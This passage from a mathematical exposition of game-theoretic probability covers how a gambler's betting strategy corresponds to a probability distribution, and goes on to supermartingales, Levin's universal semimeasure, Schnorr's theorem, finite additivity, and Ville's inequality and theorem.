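The four weights still add up to 1, because he started with 1. They are still consistent, because he bet at fair odds. For example, the weight of a first tails is K(0)P(0) = 0, which is the sum of the weights of 00 and 01, −1/2 + 1/2. But the weights are not probabilities, because the weight of 00 is negative and the three strings on which he doubles his money have a total weight of 3/2.

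If the gambler keeps doubling his bet on heads until he wins, the all-tails string of length n has weight 2¹⁻ⁿ − 1, and the other strings of that length have a total weight of 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. After ten tosses, these weights are about −0.998 and 1.998. The longer he can borrow, the closer the weight of losing every toss gets to −1 and the total weight of winning gets to 2.

We also can't recover valid forecasts. After a first tails, this bettor has no capital, so Q(0) = 0, but Q(01) = 1/2. No conditional probability q can satisfy Q(01) = qQ(0). If a bettor still has money but exceeds the limit on his bet, the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, with a capital of 1 and a price of 1/2, buying four tickets gives a "forecast" of 3/2.

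Shafer swaps the denominators in the limits on how many tickets Skeptic can buy, printing −K/ρ as the lower limit and K/(1 − ρ) as the upper one. The swap makes no difference at a price of 1/2. At a price of 0.2, however, the printed limits would allow a Skeptic with a capital of 1 to sell four tickets. He would take in 0.80 and owe 4 on heads, leaving him with −2.2, and the implied "probability" of heads would be −0.44.

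The same algebra works if strategies may go into debt. Since P(s) is never zero, such strategies match one-to-one with consistent families of weights that may be negative. The weights are probabilities exactly when the strategy never goes into debt.

### After bankruptcy

The flat bettor has nothing left after 00, so his implied forecast there would be 0/0, which is undefined.

The strategy and the distribution still match, because each can continue in only one way. A bankrupt Skeptic cannot bet, and if a distribution gives 00 probability zero, consistency and non-negativity force every longer string that starts with 00 to have probability zero too. Takeuchi and colleagues set Q(s1) = Q(s0) = 0 when the capital after s is zero.

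Bankruptcy does matter if we describe a distribution by its forecasts. In *Prequential probability*, Vovk (2009) calls a rule a *forecasting system* if it gives a probability of heads after every string, including strings that the rule itself makes impossible. A forecasting system that agrees with the flat bettor gives heads a probability of 1 after a first tails, but it must still supply a forecast after 00. That forecast could be 0.3 or 0.9 without changing the distribution. Vovk notes that forecasting systems whose forecasts all lie strictly between 0 and 1 match one-to-one with distributions that give every string positive probability.

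Kumon and colleagues require Skeptic's bet to lie strictly inside the prudent limits, which keeps the forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Strategies still match distributions without this restriction, because a bankrupt Skeptic has no choice about his bet, while a forecasting system can give any number after a string of probability zero.

### Prices that vary, and prices of 0 or 1

The price can vary from toss to toss. If Forecaster fixes in advance a rule that gives the price after every string, the price distribution P(s) is the product of the prices of the outcomes in s. The formulas above still hold, with the price after s in place of ρ.

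Forecaster may not have a rule that sets a price after every possible string of outcomes. In Shafer's version of the forecasting game, he chooses each price as he pleases after seeing the earlier outcomes, and need not have a joint distribution in mind. Without such a rule, there are no prices for strings that did not occur, so P(s) is undefined there and we cannot multiply Skeptic's capital by it. To define the implied distribution on all strings, we need Forecaster's price and Skeptic's bet after every possible string.

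Both Shafer and Vovk also let Forecaster announce a price of 0 or 1, and then the match can fail even if he has a rule. Suppose the first heads ticket is free. Skeptic can take 1,000 of them without risk. If the toss is tails he still has 1, and if it is heads he has 1,001. But the price distribution gives heads a probability of zero, so

Q(1) = 1,001 × 0 = 0 and Q(0) = 1 × 1 = 1.

If he takes no tickets, Q(1) and Q(0) have the same values as when he takes some. The two strategies give Skeptic different capital after heads, but multiplying that capital by zero removes the difference. A price of 1 causes the same problem for tails, because tails tickets are then free.

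The conversion also fails in the other direction. If Skeptic wants to bet according to a distribution with Q(1) = 0.1, he would need capital of 0.1/0 after heads, which no finite number of free tickets can give him.

When P(s) is zero, the ratio Q(s)/P(s) is undefined, and mathematicians have handled this in several ways. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014) admits only distributions Q that give probability zero to every string with probability zero under P. It then recovers the martingale from Q "almost surely", meaning that the recovered martingale may differ from the original on a set of sequences with probability zero under P. *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* leaves the capital undefined after impossible strings and counts undefined times zero as zero. If P(s) is positive, a program that computes increasingly accurate approximations of it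 will eventually confirm this. If P(s) is zero, the program may never be able to rule out a tiny positive value, so it cannot determine when to stop trying to compute Q(s)/P(s).

*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that every string has positive probability under P. This is Vovk's condition applied to the prices. If every price lies strictly between 0 and 1, each strategy again has its own distribution.

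### When there are more than two outcomes

Suppose Reality can choose −1, 0 or 1, and Skeptic can buy any number M of tickets that cost nothing and pay x, the number Reality chooses. His capital changes from K to K + Mx. The price of zero is fair only if the average of x is zero, so 1 and −1 must have the same probability. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2, with the remainder on 0, so the price determines the mean of the probability distribution P but not the rest of it.

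Let Skeptic start with 1 and set M = 1/2. The next table multiplies his capital by two distributions that both fit the price.

| Outcome x | Capital | First P | First Q | Second P | Second Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both columns for Q are probability distributions, and the game gives no reason to prefer either. In both, 1 is three times as probable as −1, which is the ratio of Skeptic's capital in the two cases. The probability of 0 differs between them because Skeptic cannot bet on 0.

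Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*. If a capital process starts at 1, never goes negative and is a martingale under every distribution in some set, then it is a likelihood ratio against each distribution in the set. The distribution in the numerator, which they call the "implied alternative", depends on which one is in the denominator. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) applies this to observations for which only the mean is given. Many kinds of distribution have the same mean, so it is unclear how to write down a single likelihood ratio, but the capital process is a likelihood ratio against each of them.

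Choosing a particular P makes Q unique, but it doesn't fully restore the match between strategies and distributions, because some distributions then have no strategy. With the first P in the table, Skeptic's capital is unchanged if the outcome is 0, whatever M is, so Q(0) is always 0.50. If he thinks 0 has a probability of 0.80, he can't express that opinion with the tickets on sale.

With two outcomes, one ticket is enough to determine the distribution and to make any fair bet. A distribution on heads and tails has one unknown, the probability of heads, and the ticket's price determines it. A fair bet also has one unknown, the number of tickets, and by choosing it Skeptic can produce any pair of final capitals whose average under the distribution equals his current capital. With three outcomes, a distribution has two unknowns, but one ticket supplies only one price and one bet. If Skeptic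 could also trade a ticket that pays 1 when the outcome is 0, its price would determine the rest of P, and he could bet by any distribution he liked, provided all three outcomes had positive probability under P. In general, k outcomes require k − 1 tickets, none of which he could copy by combining cash and the others.

*Imprecise probability trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) defines two numbers that show how much a set of prices leaves undetermined. The *upper price* of a promise is the least capital (strictly, the limit of such amounts) from which Skeptic can be sure of ending with at least what the promise pays. The *lower price* is the most that someone who already holds the promise can guarantee by betting. For a promise to pay 1 on heads, both are ρ, because Skeptic can buy or sell that ticket at ρ. In the three-outcome game, a promise to pay 1 if the outcome is 0 has an upper price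 of 1 and a lower price of 0. A promise to pay 1 if the outcome is 1 has an upper price of 1/2 and a lower price of 0, which is the same range that fair pricing allowed for the probability of that outcome.

In many betting games, the capital process is well defined, but the price alone doesn't determine a probability distribution to multiply it by. In the bounded forecasting game described in *Derandomization in Game-theoretic Probability* (2014), Forecaster announces one price, and Reality may choose any number from 0 to 1. Miyabe and Takemura treat coin tossing as a special case of this game. In Shafer's market game, a speculator buys a security at the opening price, and the closing price may be any non-negative number.

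## What the consistency condition says about the bets

We obtained the consistency condition Q(s) = Q(s1) + Q(s0) by multiplying the fairness equation

K(s) = ρK(s1) + (1 − ρ)K(s0)

by P(s). Since P(s) is never zero, dividing by it leads back again, so the two are one equation in different units. In probabilities, it means that the distributions for n and n + 1 tosses agree. In money, it means that Skeptic's capital equals the average of his two possible next capitals, weighted by the prices. For a fair coin this is the plain average, and Bienvenu and Shen use that version to define Ville's martingales.

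Skeptic can turn K(s) into a given pair of next capitals by trading tickets at price ρ exactly when this equation holds. Each string has one equation and one bet, so if a family is inconsistent at some string, Skeptic could not have made the bet there.

### Families that disagree with themselves

Let a ticket cost 1/2, and take these two distributions, one for a single toss and one for two:

| String s | Q(s) | P(s) | Q(s)/P(s) |
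|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 00 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

Both distributions sum to 1, but the first gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.6, while the second gives it 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

If the last column is Skeptic's money, he has 1.2 after heads, and the next toss takes him to 1.2 or 0.8. The difference between those amounts means that he bought 0.4 tickets, which should have taken him to 1.4 or 1.0, so he ends up 0.2 short either way. After tails he has 0.8 and sells 0.4 tickets, which should leave him with 0.6 or 1.0. The column gives him 0.8 or 1.2, which is 0.2 too much in either case.

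In general, the money that disappears after s is

[Q(s) − Q(s1) − Q(s0)]/P(s),

and a negative value means that money has appeared. The amount depends on the price. If tickets cost 0.2, the same family gives Skeptic 3 after heads, and he loses 0.5 of it. The share of his capital that he loses is one sixth in both cases, because it is the missing probability, 0.1, divided by Q(1), and neither number involves the price.

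Letting Skeptic receive gifts would damage the theory much more than letting him throw money away. With gifts, he could go from 1 to 1,000 without making a bet, and we could learn nothing about the coin from his capital. If he can throw money away but not receive gifts, his weights for the strings of length n add up to at most 1, so his average capital under P is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that he has at least c after n tosses is then at most 1/c. The same bound holds for a Skeptic who wastes nothing, so wasting money makes him a less effective gambler without making his winnings less impressive.

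### Throwing money away

Suppose, then, that Skeptic may discard an amount b(s) ≥ 0 before each bet. The fairness equation applies to what he has left, so

K(s) − b(s) = ρK(s1) + (1 − ρ)K(s0), and hence K(s) ≥ ρK(s1) + (1 − ρ)K(s0).

A capital process that satisfies this inequality is a *supermartingale*. Multiplying by P(s) gives

Q(s) ≥ Q(s1) + Q(s0),

and non-negative weights with this property form a *semimeasure*. The match between the two is still one-to-one. From the capital process we can work out each bet, which is K(s1) − K(s0), and each amount discarded, which is whatever the fairness equation leaves over. *Effective Versions of Strong Measure Zero* (2025) has the same condition for a single toss, in the form of a "superpredictor" whose probabilities for heads and tails add up to at most 1.

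The missing probability Q(s) − Q(s1) − Q(s0) equals b(s)P(s). Bienvenu and Shen interpret it as the probability that the sequence ends right after s. This interpretation is consistent with the total probability, because the weights of the strings of length n and the missing probabilities at all shorter strings always add up to 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that for every semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty string, exactly one probability measure on finite and infinite sequences agrees with the semimeasure and gives each finite string its missing probability.

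A Skeptic who never bets and throws away 10% of his capital each round has 0.9ⁿ after n tosses, whatever the outcomes, so Q(s) = 0.9ⁿP(s). His implied forecast for the next round is 0.9ρ for heads, 0.9(1 − ρ) for tails, and 0.1 for no toss at all. Under this forecast, the sequence ends after exactly n tosses with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, and its average length is nine tosses. He agrees with the price of the coin, since he gives heads a probability of ρ whenever there is a toss. Wyeth and Hutter's own example of a semimeasure, translated into bets at a price of 1/2, describes a player who throws away half his money before the first toss and then keeps the rest.

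Paying a bookmaker's cut is a more ordinary kind of waste. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and Imprecision*, let Forecaster post two prices, a higher one at which Skeptic can buy and a lower one at which he can sell. They show that Skeptic's capital is then a supermartingale at every price between the two. Suppose the prices for a heads ticket are 0.55 and 0.45, and Skeptic starts with 1 and buys one ticket. He ends with 1.45 if heads comes up and 0.45 if tails does. Measured against a price of 0.5, his average final capital is 0.95, so the bet wastes 0.05, and the implied weights are 0.725 for heads and 0.225 for tails. The bet wastes nothing when measured against a price of 0.55.

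The missing probability can be treated as the chance that the sequence ends or, as Wyeth and Hutter consider equally natural, as ignorance about what comes next. At a price of 1/2, the Skeptic who burns 10% gives heads and tails 0.45 each on the first toss. If the toss is certain to take place, the remaining 0.1 could belong to either outcome or be split between them, so the probability of heads could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. He could have made any of these forecasts by spending the burned 0.1 on tickets.

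An ordinary player gains nothing from permission to waste money. If he puts each b(s) in a drawer instead of burning it, and makes the same bets, his capital including the drawer is a martingale and never falls below what he would have had by burning the money. The permission is useful only when we ask what a program can compute about a strategy.

### Capital that a program can only approximate from below

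A function on strings is *computable* if a program can calculate its value at any string to any accuracy we request. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce, for each string, a list of fractions that never decreases and converges to the value. Each fraction is a lower bound on the value, but we may not know how close it is. For example, suppose a number is 1 if a certain program eventually halts and 1/2 if it runs forever. We can start with 1/2 and change it to 1 if we see the program halt, but while it keeps running, we cannot rule out either value.

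For consistent families, lower bounds that converge to the probabilities are enough to compute them. Levin (2026) notes in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, that a lower semicomputable measure is always computable, because the probabilities of the strings of length n must add up to 1. We can run the program on all 2ⁿ strings until the lower bounds add up to more than 0.99. The total error is then less than 0.01, so each bound is within 0.01 of the true value. This doesn't work with a semimeasure, since we don't know what the weights add up to.

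Saving the money that a supermartingale K discards turns it into a martingale, but that martingale may not be lower semicomputable even when K is. The amount discarded at s is K(s) minus an average of K(s1) and K(s0), and increasing lower bounds on these three numbers don't give a lower bound on the difference.

### Levin's universal semimeasure

A computable distribution R is at least as good as all the others, up to a constant factor, if for every computable family Q there is a constant c with Q(s) ≤ cR(s) for all s. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the translation of his 1971 dissertation, states that no such R exists and gives this as one reason for introducing semimeasures.

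No computable distribution R can stay within a constant factor c of the probabilities that every other computable distribution gives. Given R, we can build a sequence one toss at a time by computing R's forecast to within 0.05 and choosing the outcome that seems less likely. R gives each chosen outcome a probability of at most 0.55, so it gives the first 20 outcomes together a probability below 1 in 150,000. But the sequence is computable, so some computable distribution gives it probability 1. The ratio between the two distributions' probabilities grows with every toss and eventually exceeds any constant c.

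Lower semicomputable semimeasures, however, do have a largest member, up to a constant factor. Levin constructs it from machines that read the tosses of a fair coin and print heads and tails one at a time. A machine may stop printing, even if it keeps running. Let Q(s) be the probability that its output begins with s. Q is a semimeasure, and the missing probability at s is the chance that the machine prints s and nothing more. Q is also lower semicomputable, because we can run the machine for t steps on all inputs of length t, add up the probabilities of the inputs that have already led it to print s, and then increase t. Levin proves that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some such machine.

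A universal machine can imitate all of them. It uses its first few coin tosses to pick the number of a machine, and then runs that machine on the remaining tosses. In Levin's coding, each binary digit of the number appears twice, and 01 marks the end. A machine whose number has five digits therefore takes twelve tosses to pick out, which happens with probability 1/4096. If A is the universal machine's semimeasure and Q is the other machine's, then

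A(s) ≥ Q(s)/4096 for every string s.

The factor depends on the machine but not on s. Numbering the machines differently would give a different A, but any two versions are within a constant factor of each other. A is also called algorithmic probability, as in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), or a priori probability.

The universal machine has to include machines that stop printing, because we have no way to exclude them. A program can list all programs, but no program can pick out exactly those that halt on every input (Franklin and Porter, 2020, *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*). *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* draws a parallel with sets of numbers, where there is a universal set among those whose members a program can list, but none among those for which a program can decide membership.

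A must therefore lose some probability. If A were consistent, the argument about lower bounds that add up to 1 would show that it is computable. It would then be a computable distribution at least as good as every other one, and Reality's strategy shows that no such distribution exists. A Skeptic who bets by A must therefore throw money away at some strings.

### Schnorr's theorem

Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a random infinite sequence in 1966. A sequence is not random under a computable P if some program, given any ε > 0, lists strings whose probabilities under P add up to at most ε, and the sequence begins with one of those strings. For example, 101010… is not random at fair prices, because a program can list just its first n terms, which have probability 2⁻ⁿ, choosing n large enough that 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* under P if no such program exists for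 it.

Claus-Peter Schnorr proved around 1970 that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable martingale grows without bound along it.

Suppose first that such a martingale, starting from 1, grows without bound along the sequence. Then for any c a program can list the strings on which the capital exceeds c, because it will eventually find a lower bound above c for each of them. It can leave out whatever the list already covers. The total probability of the listed strings is at most 1/c, since otherwise a Skeptic who stopped betting once the capital reached c would have an average capital above 1. So for every c, the sequence begins with a string from a list whose total probability is at most 1/c.

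Now suppose a program confines the sequence. For each ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it produces a list of strings. For each string in each list, Skeptic buys a promise that pays 1 if the sequence begins with that string. A promise on the string u costs P(u), so the first list costs at most 1/2, the second at most 1/4, and all of them together at most 1. The sequence begins with a string from each list, so he collects 1 from each, and his capital grows without bound. We can approximate his capital from below by counting only the promises on strings the program has listed so far.

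The second half of the proof leaves a difficulty about Skeptic's initial capital. The promises may cost less than 1 altogether, and the total may not be computable, because the program can always add another string. Bienvenu and Shen mention in passing that Schnorr's martingales may start from a non-computable amount. The theorem would fail if they had to start from exactly 1. A lower semicomputable martingale that starts from 1 corresponds to a lower semicomputable consistent family, so both are computable, and Schnorr proved that some sequences are not Martin-Löf random even though no computable martingale grows without bound on them. To keep both the theorem and the initial capital of 1, we have to let Skeptic throw away the money he doesn't need for promises. De Cooman and colleagues do this by defining randomness with supermartingales that start from 1, and Schnorr had already shown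 that supermartingales serve as well as martingales.

Schnorr objected that there was no good reason to approximate a player's capital from below but not from above, and he thought the definition excluded too many sequences. One-sided approximation is indeed a problem for betting. To play, Skeptic needs the number M(s) = K(s1) − K(s0), and rising lower bounds on two amounts don't bound their difference in either direction. A lower semicomputable strategy is a well-defined function on strings, but its program may never determine how much to stake. Schnorr's definition uses only computable martingales and counts a win only if the capital rises infinitely often above some computable function that grows without bound. More sequences pass this test than pass Martin-Löf's.

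### One semimeasure for every computable price

Suppose P is computable and gives every string positive probability. If K is any lower semicomputable supermartingale at these prices, starting from 1, then KP is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Some constant c therefore satisfies K(s)P(s) ≤ cA(s), and dividing by P(s) gives

K(s) ≤ c · A(s)/P(s) for every string s.

The supermartingale A/P is thus the largest up to a constant factor. A Skeptic who bets by A always has at least 1/c of the rival's capital, even when Reality's moves favor the rival.

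A is built from machines that print strings, and neither this construction nor the comparison between semimeasures depends on ticket prices. We use the price only when we divide A by P, so the same A gives the largest supermartingale at a price of 0.5, at 0.9, or under any computable rule that changes the price from toss to toss. P must be computable because we need lower bounds on P to approximate KP from below and upper bounds on P to approximate A/P from below.

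The resulting capital can still vary enormously with the price. Suppose that 90 of the first 100 tosses are heads. The string s of these tosses is about 10¹⁶ times as probable at a price of 0.9 as at 0.5. Since A(s) is the same at both prices, a Skeptic who bets by A has about 10¹⁶ times as much money if tickets cost 0.5 as if they cost 0.9.

Levin used this to give one criterion of randomness for all computable distributions. A sequence is random under P exactly when A(s)/P(s) stays bounded along it. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) includes a stronger form, in which the ratio tends to infinity on every sequence that is not random. So if a Skeptic bets by A on such a sequence, then for any target there is a time after which his capital never falls below it.

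In a letter to Kolmogorov, which Bienvenu and Shen reproduce, Levin wrote that he liked this result a lot and thought it closer to Kolmogorov's original idea than Martin-Löf's definition was. He admitted a small drawback. If the best test designed for a particular P gives evidence of strength m against P, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, he could guarantee only about m − 2 log₂ m from A. The difference doesn't change which infinite sequences count as random.

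If the price is not computable, one semimeasure may no longer be enough. *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* (2019) considers supermartingales of the form Q/P in which the program for Q has no access to the price. Suppose the digits of the price contain enough information to determine which programs halt. Then some sequence is not random at that price, yet no supermartingale of this form, including A/P, grows without bound on it. To win on that sequence, Skeptic needs a program that can look up the digits of the price, so his semimeasure has to depend on the price.

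## Infinite sequences without a measure on them

Every formula in the correspondence between strategies and distributions involves only finite strings. For example, we calculate the implied probability of 110 from Skeptic's capital after 110 and the prices of three tickets, whether play then stops or continues forever.

But many well-known theorems of probability are about infinite sequences. By the strong law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in tosses of a fair coin converges to one half with probability one. No finite number of tosses settles whether the proportion converges, so a consistent family doesn't directly give this event a probability. The lecture notes *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) use limiting frequencies as their example of events that finitely many tosses cannot describe. Adding up the probabilities of single sequences doesn't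 give the event's probability either, because each infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero.

### The extension to infinite sequences

An event is *finite-time* if, for some fixed n, the first n tosses determine whether it happens. Under a consistent family, the probability of such an event is the sum of the probabilities of the strings of length n on which it happens. These probabilities are *finitely additive*, meaning that if two finite-time events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

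Under a *countably additive* measure, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The measure assigns a probability to every *Borel set*, which is any event we can build from finite-time events by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Convergence of the proportion of heads to one half is a Borel set, because it means that for every positive integer k there is some toss after which the proportion stays within 1/k of one half.

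By Carathéodory's extension theorem, which Bienvenu and Merkle (2008) state for binary sequences in *Constructive equivalence relations on computable probability measures*, every consistent family extends to exactly one countably additive measure on the Borel sets. The theorem requires countable additivity to hold already among the finite-time events. It does for coin tosses, because if an infinite list of strings covers a finite-time event, then finitely many strings from the list also cover it.

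If every infinite binary sequence begins with some string on a list, then finitely many strings on the list cover all the sequences, where a string covers the sequences that begin with it. Suppose instead that no finite part of the list covers them all. Then no finite part covers all the sequences beginning with 1, or none covers all those beginning with 0, since otherwise we could combine two finite parts. We can choose an outcome for which no finite part is enough, then repeat the argument for the next toss, and so on. This produces an infinite sequence in which, after each toss, no finite part of the list covers all the continuations. But the sequence begins with some string u on the list, and u alone covers everything that begins with u, which is a contradiction.

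Topologists call this property *compactness*. If infinitely many mutually exclusive finite-time events make up another finite-time event, then finitely many of them already do so and the rest are empty. So finite additivity is enough here. Carathéodory's construction then assigns any other Borel set the infimum of the total probabilities of the lists of strings that cover it. The extension is unique because two countably additive measures that agree on finite-time events also agree on complements and on limits of increasing events, and these operations generate every Borel set from the finite-time events.

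The compactness argument depends on each toss having only finitely many outcomes. If a toss could produce any whole number, a finitely additive distribution could give every number probability zero. These probabilities would add up to zero, even though some number must come up.

Takeuchi and colleagues can therefore do without the extension, but anyone who wants it can have it.

### What finite additivity leaves open

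Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, argued from 1930 that countable additivity is not part of what probability means. Regazzini (2012) explains in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* that de Finetti regarded probabilities as the prices at which a person will accept bets of any size, on either side. He required only that no finite combination of bets make that person lose for certain, which implies that the prices are finitely additive. Defining the total gain from an infinite combination of bets would require further conditions, which Regazzini considers foreign to the ordinary meaning of probability.

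De Finetti also proved that we can always extend such prices to any larger class of events, though there may be many ways to do so. We can give a new event E any probability that is at least as high as that of every finite-time event contained in E and no higher than that of any finite-time event containing E.

Let E be the event that the proportion of heads converges. Any finite string can be followed by tails forever, in which case the proportion converges to 0. It can also be followed by alternating blocks of heads and tails, each ten times as long as everything before it, in which case the proportion never converges. So no finite string determines whether E occurs. The only finite-time event contained in E is therefore the impossible event, and the only one containing E is the certain event. Under finite additivity alone, E can have any probability from 0 to 1.

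We can construct the extreme cases. If we toss a fair coin n times and then write tails for ever, the resulting distribution agrees with a fair coin on every event that the first n tosses settle. We then take a limit of these distributions as n grows. Regazzini points out that a limit of finitely additive probabilities is finitely additive, although it may not be countably additive even if every distribution in the sequence is. This limit agrees with a fair coin on any fixed number of tosses, but gives probability 1 to the event that heads comes up only finitely often, so the proportion of heads converges with probability 1. If we write the growing blocks instead of tails, the proportion converges with probability 0. Mixing the two limits in the right proportions gives any probability of convergence in between. (For some events the sequence of probabilities may have no ordinary limit, and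 assigning probabilities to those events requires the axiom of choice or something similar.) Berti, Regazzini and Rigo, in *Modes of Convergence in the Coherent Framework*, give conditions under which an extension can assign probability 1 to the convergence of much more general sequences.

Someone who adopted the first limit could never learn that it was wrong. After every string, the conditional probability that heads comes up only finitely often is still 1, even if the tosses go 101010… forever. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) investigates cases of this kind, in which conditional probabilities approach certainty for a false hypothesis.

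Kolmogorov wrote in his 1933 book that an event with probability zero on a single trial might still happen in a long enough series of trials. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, shows that this is compatible with Kolmogorov's first five axioms. He describes a finitely additive probability on sequences of 0s and 1s under which each term is 0 with probability 1, but a 1 appears somewhere with probability 1. For every fixed n, the first 1 comes after position n with probability 1.

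Given Kolmogorov's first five axioms, his sixth, continuity, is equivalent to countable additivity, so it rules out probabilities that are only finitely additive. Kolmogorov thought it almost impossible to explain the axiom's empirical meaning. *Beyond finite additivity* calls the axiom indispensable for proving theorems that hold "with probability one", but leaves open whether we should adopt it.

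### Ville's inequality

Skeptic's capital gives another way to decide which events in an infinite game are improbable. If he starts with 1 and uses a prudent strategy, the probability under P that his capital reaches C or more within n tosses is at most 1/C. This is Ville's inequality, which has a short proof using the implied distribution Q.

List the strings u, of length at most n, at which his capital first reaches C. No listed string is the beginning of another, so at most one of them can occur, and their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. At each of them K(u) ≥ C, so Q(u) = K(u)P(u) ≥ C · P(u). Adding these inequalities gives

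Σ P(u) ≤ (1/C) Σ Q(u) ≤ 1/C.

The bound applies to the highest capital Skeptic reaches during play, even if he loses it before the nth toss. It can fail if his strategy is not prudent, because Q may then have negative weights. For example, a gambler who doubles his bet after every loss at a price of 1/2 reaches a capital of 2 within ten tosses with probability 1,023/1,024.

The bound doesn't depend on n, which suggests that the probability of *ever* reaching C is at most 1/C. Bienvenu and Merkle state the inequality in this form for countably additive measures. Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2022) write in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* that Doob read Ville's thesis and credited him with the result.

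The step from "within n tosses, for every n" to "ever" requires countable additivity. For example, if tickets cost 1/2 and Skeptic always bets by a forecast of 0.6, heads multiplies his capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If a fair coin decides the first n outcomes and every later outcome is heads, his capital is positive after n tosses and grows without limit from then on. In the limit as n grows, this gives a finitely additive probability under which he reaches a million with probability 1, although his chance of doing so within any fixed number of tosses is still at most one in a million.

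### Betting on an event

No smaller bound than 1/C would hold for every strategy. Let E be an event that n tosses settle, with probability ε > 0 under P. A promise to pay 1 if E happens costs ε, so Skeptic can buy 1/ε of them with his initial capital. After a string s each promise is worth P(E | s), the conditional probability of E. His capital is therefore

K(s) = P(E | s)/ε,

and it ends at 1/ε if E happens and at 0 if it doesn't. The implied distribution is

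Q(s) = K(s)P(s) = P(E | s)P(s)/P(E) = P(s | E).

Betting everything on an event therefore means betting according to the price distribution conditioned on that event. Suppose a ticket costs 1/2 and Skeptic bets everything on three heads in a row. The event has probability 1/8, and if it happens, his capital grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. The implied distribution gives the string 111 probability 1.

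A bet on a majority of heads in three tosses is less drastic:

| Tosses so far | Probability of a majority of heads | Capital | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 or 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | |

The first forecast is 3/4 because three of the four strings with a majority of heads begin with heads. The first two bets in a wager on the majority are the same as those of the flat bettor, who bought one ticket each time, so the capitals are also the same over those two tosses.

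### Ville's theorem

Ville's theorem extends this connection to infinite play. An event E has probability zero under P exactly when some prudent strategy makes Skeptic's capital grow without bound on every sequence in E.

One direction follows from Ville's inequality, as in the first half of Schnorr's theorem. For any C, the strings at which the capital first reaches C cover E, and their total probability is at most 1/C.

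For the other direction, Skeptic divides his money into infinitely many accounts. Suppose the coin is fair and E is the event that heads comes up only finitely often. Every sequence in E is a finite string followed by tails forever, so we can number these sequences 1, 2, 3, …. Skeptic puts 1/2 in the first account, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. He always bets all of account k on the next outcome in sequence k. If Reality produces that sequence, the account doubles at every toss and his total capital goes to infinity.

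This is a reason to reject the finitely additive probability under which heads almost surely comes up only finitely often. Every bet Skeptic makes is fair under that probability, and he never risks more than his starting capital of 1, yet he becomes infinitely rich with probability 1.

In the general proof, Skeptic uses the same accounts but bets on lists of strings, as in the second half of Schnorr's theorem, except that no program has to produce the lists. If E has probability zero, then for every k some list covers E and has total probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Account k receives 2⁻ᵏ and bets all of it on the event Gₖ that the sequence begins with a string on the kth list. On every sequence in E, account k eventually holds at least 2ᵏ and stops betting, so Skeptic's capital tends to infinity. His implied distribution is a weighted average of P conditioned on G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, with weights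 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Skeptic's total capital stays finite at every finite stage, even though he has infinitely many accounts. After a string s has occurred, no account can have multiplied its money by more than 1/P(s), so together they hold at most 1/P(s). The sum of their bets also converges, so Skeptic still announces a single number M before each toss.

Here countable additivity comes from the way Skeptic can divide his capital. If each of the events E₁, E₂, E₃, … has probability zero, he can put half his capital on a strategy that makes him infinitely rich if E₁ happens, a quarter on one that does the same for E₂, and so on. The combined strategy makes him infinitely rich if any of the events happens, so their union also has probability zero. In the coin game this answers part of de Finetti's objection, because each toss involves one ordinary bet with a definite gain. A follower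 of de Finetti could still object that Skeptic becomes infinitely rich only if play never ends.

In *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009) study more general games, in which axioms describe the bets available in each round. They regard the countable version of the addition rule as the most controversial of their axioms and show that most of their results hold without it. This rule holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes in each round, as in coin tossing.

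Not everyone saw the point of Ville's theorem at the time. Bienvenu and Shen quote the probabilist William Feller's review of one of Ville's first papers. Feller understood that Ville wanted to replace von Mises's selection rules so that gamblers could exclude any event of probability zero, but found Ville's reasons unfathomable.

### Upper and lower probability

Ruf and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for events of positive probability: an event has probability at most a exactly when some strategy that starts with capital 1 exceeds every level below 1/a whenever the event happens. Conversely, we can define an event's probability by the cost of such a strategy.

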